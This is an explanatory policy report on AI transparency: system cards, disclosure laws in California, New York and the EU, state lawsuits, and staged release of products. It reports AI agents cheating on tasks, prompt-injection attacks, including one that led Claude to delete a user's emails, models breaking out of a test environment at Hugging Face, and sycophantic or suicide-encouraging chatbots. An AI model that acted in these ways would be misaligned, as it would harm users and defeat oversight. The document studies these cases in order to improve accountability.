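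The zeros in the table are more reliable because a single counterexample would have disproved each one, and the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting it. They note that they measured only what companies make public, so a company with a low score may keep excellent internal records. Much of the evidence dates from May 2026 or earlier, before the GPT-6 cards.

### When should a change require a new disclosure?

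Rules and company policies often require new tests after a "material" or "substantial" change, without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- If an update moves the model's abilities or refusals past a set threshold, or gives it a dangerous new ability, the company repeats its safety tests.
- If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift too far, the company updates its documentation.
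- If the company changes a component such as a filter, the standing instructions or the tools the model can use, it records the change publicly within a set time.

The first two depend on which prompts the company uses. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 might have gone unnoticed on mathematics and coding questions, but would have stood out on prompts where users described terrible business ideas. Companies could also train their models to behave consistently on the known prompts while their behavior changed on others. The researchers suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some secret, which would help but not solve the problem.

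The third trigger is simpler to apply, because a company knows when it has edited its filters. But it could produce so many notices about trivial changes that readers miss the few important ones. A log that outside testers could search, with a short alert to users when a change affected safety, would probably work better than announcing every change to everyone. The proposal would also legally protect people who benchmark models in good faith, because disclosure is less useful if nobody is allowed to check it.

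### What investors learn

Companies sometimes describe risks more plainly to investors than to users. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. It told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The same month, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

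The "as is" clause in Anthropic's consumer terms, by contrast, protects the company without describing any particular failure. This is partly because investors can sue over a misleading share offering, which gives the company good reason to be specific with them, whereas it risks little by giving users a vague warning.

An investor filing is a poor substitute for a system card. It covers risks to the business, so it may omit a harm that hurts users but not profits. Lawyers also tend to list remote risks to be safe, so the company may not think a listed risk is likely. But listing a risk does show that somebody thought of it, and a company that warns shareholders about lawsuits over a certain kind of injury will have trouble persuading a court that the injury was unforeseeable.

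### Comparable figures from outside

Companies mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones, which doesn't help someone choosing between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs the same tests on different companies' models. In 25 scenarios measuring how often AI agents cheat on tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

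No single company's card would have revealed these differences. The gap between the two Google models also shows that a company's name is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. But the figures cover only cheating by agents, and a model that never cheats may still have other faults, such as flattering lonely users. Gray Swan also works with some of the companies it ranks. For example, OpenAI's Astra card includes a Gray Swan test in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

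In August, the research organisation Transluce published a comparison of 77 model versions from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between these models and people in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as stories and role-play about suicide.

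OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people seek mental health support from their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how the apps differ from the APIs that most outsiders test. The study depended on this cooperation, but none of the companies could have published its results alone.

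### Reasons to withhold information

Keeping some details secret protects the public. If a company published the exact wording that defeats its filters, people could use it the same day. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies publish summaries about the models they use in their own research and show the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. Outside testing can be useful even if the public doesn't see the details. The paper cites a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

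Companies also have real trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power can reveal a company's research strategy, and that news of a big shift towards internal use might push rivals to speed up. They suggest giving such information to regulators first and publishing it after a delay, or publishing only rough proportions. They admit that companies may also want to hide information because it makes them look bad, and that these measures would not remove that motive.

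Both arguments are weak for everyday harms. A competitor can't copy a model just by learning that it plays down 2% of medical emergencies, and an attacker gains little from knowing that its safeguards weaken after 100 messages. A company might worry that customers would leave if they saw such figures, especially if its rivals published nothing, which is a reason to have every company report the same figures.

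The opposite worry is that companies publish too much to absorb. Few ChatGPT users will read 70 pages to reach the chapter on dangerous capabilities, and most people have no use for it. Researchers need the full document because a summary can hide a badly designed test, but users need perhaps a page on what the product often gets wrong, who should be especially careful and what has changed since the last version. OpenAI puts a short overview at the top of its cards, but the company chooses what to include, and the November overview left out teenagers, health and emotional reliance.

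## What does the law require companies to disclose?

Companies voluntarily publish most of the information they release about everyday harms, such as bad medical advice. The most detailed disclosure laws in force in December 2026 deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks. The law mainly entitles ordinary users to a notice that they are talking to a machine.

### What developers must publish

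The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. By the day they release such a model, or a substantially modified version of one, these companies must publish a report with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies can publish this information in a system card.

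SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

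SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds and outside testing, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or require outside tests. An analysis for the California Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach". Still, the law requires a company to follow whatever framework it publishes.

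The company also has a lot of say over which updates need a new report, because its own framework sets out how it decides whether a model has changed substantially. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update of April 2025 to be subtle, so it might not have reported the update under such a rule. Even a full report could have left out the flattery, because flattery isn't a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has some of the same duties but faces no fine under SB 53 for ignoring them.

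New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, follows SB 53 closely and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and pay the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further reporting rules, so New York's requirements may become stricter without a new law.

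New York's RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill had set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews, a writer for the privacy association IAPP, says the technology industry's pressure on the bill's sponsors weakened the final text.

### What developers must report to authorities

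Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York will allow 72 hours. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Few incidents would meet the definition. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

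OpenAI might therefore not have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and it isn't clear that a model that escapes through a software flaw has deceived anyone. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states complained in their letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

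Large developers must also send California regular summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The public can't see these summaries or the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation.

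The European Union's AI Act covers more companies and more kinds of harm than California's law. With some exceptions for open models, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of those models must also assess the risks and report serious incidents.

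A single death can be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives them 10 days to make a first report after learning that their model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. If OpenAI learned that ChatGPT had probably contributed to a user's suicide in France, it would have to tell the AI Office, but a similar death in California would not be a critical safety incident under that state's law.

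The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrections or a withdrawal, and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Access to the models could also let the office check whether the version a company serves is the one the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders cannot check this.

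These powers are useful only if the office hears about problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The office has since opened channels for complaints from the public and for whistleblowers.

Some company frameworks have clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases an unsafe model. The AI Office has said that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). SB 53 contains no such limit, so a Californian company could loosen its safeguards because of a competitor and still follow its framework.

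### What companies must tell users

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, or to write published text on matters of public interest, generally has to disclose that too.

AI-generated text, images, audio and video must also carry a mark that software can read. Systems already on the market by 2 August had until 2 December to add it (Lewis Silkin, 2026). According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, this delay never applied to the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for missing marks at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

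The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) attributes the delay to an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, sets further requirements for companion chatbots and has also applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The operator must say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish the details, and refer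 users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. The law doesn't require these reminders for adults, so it would not have required any for Allan Brooks, the recruiter who talked to ChatGPT for more than 14 hours a day.

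From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The numbers will be hard to interpret because a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing them. The count also leaves out the most important cases, the people the chatbot failed to refer.

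Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The law's scope is less certain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators of general-purpose chatbots may not know whether the law applies to them. ChatGPT seems to fit the law's definition, since it remembers earlier conversations and many people use it for company, but a court could disagree.

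The table shows where these laws stood in early December 2026.

| Law | What companies must disclose | Who receives it | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, launch report, critical incidents | The public and a state office | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
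| SB 243 (California) | AI notice, suicide procedure, yearly referral counts | Users, the public and a state office | No fixed maximum; users can sue | In force, with yearly reports from July 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, serious incidents | Mainly the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
| AI Act, transparency rules | AI notice, machine-readable marks, deepfake labels | Users and audiences | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |

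### Can the federal government override the state laws?

Federal action has not displaced state AI laws so far. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state AI laws that conflicted with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't displace state law either.

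However, a state can change a law under pressure before a court rules. Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its broader AI Act of 2024, and in May 2026 it replaced the Act with a version based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version had lost many important testing and safety requirements.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would spare state protections for minors, so much of SB 243 would probably survive. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the bill. If Congress agrees, someone will have to decide whether, for example, a state law with a faster deadline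 but a smaller fine is more protective.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them.

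OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had explained that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the model could work by itself for long periods.

This defence would probably work better against a charge of making a misleading statement than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it contains no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required when OpenAI released the model. If the explanation in the safety report changed the rule instead of clarifying it, OpenAI also had to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

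The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No outcome appears to be public, and the Midas Project can't take the case to court itself. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the possible violation was embarrassing because the law requires so little.

The complaint still shows how publication can help. OpenAI had published both the framework and the report, so an outside group could compare the company's promise with its conduct within days of the release. But the case also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break.

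### The older rule against misleading consumers

State consumer protection laws cover many ordinary harms that SB 53 does not. A company generally breaks these laws if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The state usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer was injured.

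In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to use this rule against a chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers at O'Melveny, describes the state's claim that the company presented its app as safe for minors. Kentucky also alleges that the company failed to disclose that its characters could claim to be real when talking with children.

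Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) accuses the company of ignoring internal and external warnings and playing down the risks to consumers, and disputes what OpenAI claims on its web page about parental controls. The state also brings claims for negligence and defective design, which don't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, repayment of profits and an order to change OpenAI's conduct.

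The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $10 billion if the court counted each of a million misled users, but $10,000 if it counted one misleading web page. Florida can collect these penalties only if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, so OpenAI's internal messages could be very important evidence.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states object to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app, and to its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety. They also say that OpenAI falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical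 advice and poor tax advice. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, but nine state courts, including Florida's, may now consider much the same claims and could reach different answers. No court has found the allegations true.

In the private lawsuits over suicides and violence, OpenAI has pointed to its safeguards, its warnings and its users' conduct, and it may do the same against the states. It could also argue that "trustworthy and reliable" is a general boast that no reasonable person would take as a measurable fact. The states have a stronger case where OpenAI made a specific claim, such as one about what a parental control does, because a court can check whether it was true.

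### Safety claims and small print

If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, the states can ask whether the company believed that claim, given the clause that makes users rely on the product at their "sole risk." The clause probably wouldn't help OpenAI much, because courts generally judge an advertisement by the overall impression it makes, and small print rarely corrects a misleading headline.

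The warnings help OpenAI in one respect, since it never told users that ChatGPT was always right. But OpenAI didn't acknowledge until August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Evidence that it knew this earlier and kept reassuring parents would greatly strengthen the states' case.

A state suing to enforce its own law isn't bound by the arbitration clause or liability cap in a company's terms, because it never accepted them. These suits are therefore useful where individual users would give up on a claim, although the penalties, like regulators' fines, normally go to the state rather than to users.

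### What companies object to

Companies complain about compliance costs and conflicting rules. Trump warned of "50 discordant" state standards in his order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A small company might struggle if every state defined a chatbot differently and required a different notice.

The objection that separate state laws overburden companies is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand. Both laws impose most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the biggest developers already published frameworks and system cards. The deadlines differ, but a company that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both. New York also amended its law partly to match California's. A single federal law would be simpler, but if Congress blocked the state laws without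 replacing them, companies would save only a little work and the public would lose the reports.

The objection to SB 243 is stronger because the law covers companies of any size and lets users sue. An industry coalition led by TechNet opposed the bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that, under the proposed bill, an assistant built mainly for business could count as a companion if people could also use it socially. If an operator failed to send one required reminder to each of 100,000 teenagers, and all of them could show an injury, the minimum damages would be $100 million. Most of them probably couldn't, but the company might still have to pay lawyers to establish that.

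California's final law also omits two provisions that an earlier analysis for the state legislature described in the bill: regular independent audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use. Those provisions would have cost companies more, but they would also have helped users more than another notice.

### Harms the laws leave out

Many of the harms consumers suffer fall outside the laws on catastrophic risk. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, far fewer than SB 53's threshold of more than 50. A chatbot that wrongly reassured thousands of people with chest pain might cause more than 50 deaths, but in separate incidents, and none would involve a weapon, a crime by the model or an escape from control. SB 243 covers suicide but not medical advice, delusions or flattery. None of these laws requires a company to publish how often its chatbot plays down an emergency.

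California can use SB 53's ban on misleading statements against a company that lies about the risk of a biological attack, but not against one that lies about how its chatbot treats lonely teenagers. In the second case, the state has to rely on older consumer law, which punishes misleading claims and some omissions but doesn't tell companies which tests to run or when to publish the results. A cautious company could respond by saying less about safety.

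An AI notice helps users who have mistaken a chatbot for a person, but many harmed users hadn't made that mistake. The people who mourned GPT-4o, for example, knew it was a machine. Someone who believes that a machine is revealing secrets of the universe needs a different product or another person's help. Labels on political deepfakes have a similar weakness. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that transparency rules can't by themselves deal with foreign interference and political division.

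Disclosure helps most when it reaches someone who can act on it. A regulator can order a correction, an insurer can raise its premiums and a watchdog can file a complaint, even if no user reads the document. Disclosure does much less for bystanders. For example, labeling a fake nude as artificial doesn't undo the humiliation of the woman it depicts.

The EU has gone beyond disclosure rules and, since 2 December 2026, has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI-generated images.

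## Which ways of releasing a product limit the harm?

A company that first releases a product to a small group can find some of its faults before they reach most users. This works only if the group is large enough for the harm to appear, someone is counting the cases of harm, and the company can still stop the rollout.

Suppose a fault harms one in 100,000 users each week. If the company gives the product to 100 million people at once and takes two weeks to find and fix the fault, about 2,000 people suffer harm. If it starts with 1% of them, the number is about 20. A much smaller trial would probably reveal nothing:

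| People in the trial | Expected cases in a week | Chance of at least one case | Highest plausible rate if no case appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 3 in 1,000,000 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If the true weekly rate is p, the chance that n people all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a week without a case rules out higher rates with roughly 95% confidence. A company that sees no cases among 1,000 testers therefore can't exclude a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 cases a week among 100 million users.

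These figures assume that the company notices every case. If it notices only one in 10, a trial with a million users is no more informative than one with 100,000 users in which every case is noticed, and there is a 37% chance that the company sees nothing in the first week. If nobody is looking for cases, the trial still harms 20 people, the company widens access, and the fault then harms 1,000 people a week.

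Someone also has to decide in advance what to look for. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some harms, such as an agent deleting its user's inbox, are easy to recognise once they happen, but others are hard to separate from what would have happened anyway. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania in an ordinary week. Ten more would go unnoticed in a trial of that size, so the company would need a larger trial and a comparison group, or to read the conversations.

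Releasing a product in several steps, each to more users, works better than using one step because the larger groups reveal rarer faults. A fault that harms one user in 10 million each week has an 18% chance of appearing during two weeks with a million users. During another two weeks with 10 million users, the chance is 86%, and the fault would harm two people on average. But each step has to last long enough for the harm to appear. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began giving GPT-6 to paying ChatGPT users on 7 October and to free users the next day. One day is long enough to discover that a feature crashes, but too short to discover that it slowly makes some people dependent.

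### Choosing the first users

In an opt-in trial, people volunteer to use an unfinished product. They know it may go wrong, and many are keen to report faults. But volunteers tend to be more confident with technology than other users, so they may avoid mistakes that others would make.

In a percentage rollout, the company gives the new version to users picked at random. Because this trial group resembles everyone else, the company can compare it with the people who still have the old version. But the users in the trial group did not ask to be testers and may not know they are.

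When the main danger is deliberate misuse, a company can restrict a product to people it has vetted. OpenAI, for example, requires university laboratories to get approval before they can use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. Vetting keeps out most people with bad intentions, but it fails if someone steals an approved account or an approved user is dishonest.

Age limits keep a product away from people it is especially likely to harm. These limits fail when children lie about their age or software estimates it wrongly. A trial limited to adults reveals very little about how the product affects teenagers, so a company that later admits teenagers should start again with a small group.

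The same problem arises with any vulnerable group that a trial underrepresents. Suppose the fault harms only people who are already in a mental health crisis, and such people are a tenth as common among the volunteers as among ordinary users. A trial with a million volunteers would then produce about one case a week instead of 10, with a 14% chance of no cases in two weeks. With so few people in crisis in the trial, the company might wrongly conclude that the product was safe. A random sample of users in a later step would help. Simulating conversations with people in crisis would also help without exposing anyone to harm, but it can't show what would happen to a real person afterwards.

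### Limiting what the product can do

A company can also release a product to many people but leave a risky feature off until the user turns it on. This cautious default protects people who never look at the settings, which is most people. It does less for someone who turns the feature on because the app keeps suggesting it.

Limits on actions matter most for agents, which can spend money or send messages. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before some actions and required the user to watch it during sensitive tasks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that subscribers on the $20 and $30 plans would get 40 messages a month. Whether or not OpenAI set this cap for safety, it limits how much damage one user's agent can do.

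Asking users to confirm an action works well if they can judge it from what the screen shows, as they can with a price. They can't easily tell whether an agent should open a particular link. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may also approve the next one without reading it.

Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison welcomed the admission but did not think safety measures that usually work were a credible solution, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". A determined attacker keeps trying, and if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

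Small trials also have this weakness. Criminals have little reason to attack a product with 1,000 users, so few attacks during a trial may reflect a lack of interest rather than good security. A company has to attack its own product to find out how well it would hold up.

### Undoing a release

A rollback restores an earlier version of the product, which stops further harm from the new one and gives staff time to look for the cause. OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A rollback can't retrieve an email an agent has sent or money it has spent. The company must also keep the old version ready to run, and it may face protests from users who like the new one.

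An incident response plan sets out who decides to stop a product, on what evidence, and what happens next. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies release products in stages, have procedures for responding to previously unknown risks, and assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In the example with 100 million users, about 140 more people come to harm each day the company debates whether the problem is real, compared with one or two if the product has been released at 1% scale.

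A good plan also covers people whom the product has already affected. They may need to change a password, cancel a payment or see a doctor, but may not know to if the company fixes the fault without telling them. Staff also need a way to report problems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A plan fails if warnings don't reach someone who can act on them, as may have happened with the 2022 complaint about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot.

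### From GPT-2 to levels of access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2. In February it published the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers, including a Cornell University team that asked people how credible they found the model's text. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

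That doesn't prove the delay prevented any harm, since there may have been little to prevent. Staged release can also delay a danger only until other people can build the same thing. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model by how much access they give outsiders. At the closed end, only the developer can use the model. The middle levels are gradual release, access through a website or app that the developer runs, and access through an API. At the open end, people can download the model, either alone or with its code, training data and documentation. Each move towards openness lets more outsiders study and improve the model but leaves the developer with less control. A developer that runs the model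 on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and change the filters, but it can't do this for copies that people run themselves.

The first stages of GPT-2's release differed in model size, and anyone could download each model. Companies now more often stage access to the same model, starting with their own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research, testing and closely monitoring them in internal use, and then adding protections against misuse for outside users. Early failures then mainly affect the company if the isolation works, but it failed at Hugging Face.

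### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's release of Claude for Chrome was close to a textbook staged release. This browser extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In August 2025, Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan, with a waiting list for others.

Anthropic had first run its own attacks on the extension, using 123 test cases that covered 29 kinds of attack. Without new protections, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one, a fake message about email security told Claude to delete the user's emails, and Claude deleted them without asking. With the new protections, the success rate fell to 11.2%. Anthropic published both figures, so volunteers could see how often these attacks still worked.

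The company also advised users to start with trusted sites and avoid those with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. It blocked Claude from some kinds of sites, including financial services, and required confirmation before purchases and other risky actions. These limits protected users better than the advice did, because they worked even for people who had not read it.

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and in December to its other paying customers. With the first expansion, it reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks to about 1% in a test where the attacker adapted its methods. It warned that this was still a meaningful risk. The August test was different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic had at least linked wider access to a measurement of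 the main danger.

The number of people who would be harmed at that rate is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how often ordinary users face an attack, and attacks may become more frequent as more people use agents. If a million users each faced one such attack in a year and 1% of the attacks worked, 10,000 would succeed. A trial with 1,000 people could show how they used the extension and whether they understood the confirmations, but it was too small to measure rare harms.

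### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it already knew the model was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Mythos Preview was therefore not a consumer product, but its release affected anyone who uses a phone or a bank.

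Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It restricted access so that defenders could repair such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It also published a long system card so that the public could read about the model's risks, even though they could not use the model.

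The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. This order is sensible because a safeguard failure does less damage on a weaker model. Wider access therefore depended on whether the safeguards worked. A period without incidents among the partners would not have shown that they did, because large companies with security teams were unlikely to misuse the model as a criminal would.

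Restricting access can fail through a single weak point. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had reached the model through one of Anthropic's outside contractors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in each month, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 40%. A leak to a few people is still less dangerous than access for everyone, and Anthropic could cut off the unauthorised users because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled.

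### Dots

Releasing a new product on a model that is already in use makes it easier to trace the source of a fault. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 on GPT-6 Astra, which had been in public use for nearly four weeks. Dots are agents with their own cloud computers that keep working between conversations, on tasks such as scheduling, travel and budgeting (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Less than a day before the launch, OpenAI had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026).

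At first only adults with a Pro or Business Premium plan could have a dot. Pro cost at least $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Large organisations could try a beta version, which was off by default.

OpenAI released some of the riskier abilities later than the agents themselves. On 28 October it began to let American Pro users exchange texts with their dots. The dot could text only its owner, so it could not pester or deceive anyone else by that route. Purchases followed on 13 November for the same users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026), a later edition of the release notes, the user saw the merchant, items, total and card before each payment and approved it with a fingerprint or face scan. This confirmation is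 well designed because it shows people what they need to know to refuse. The dot never received the real card number.

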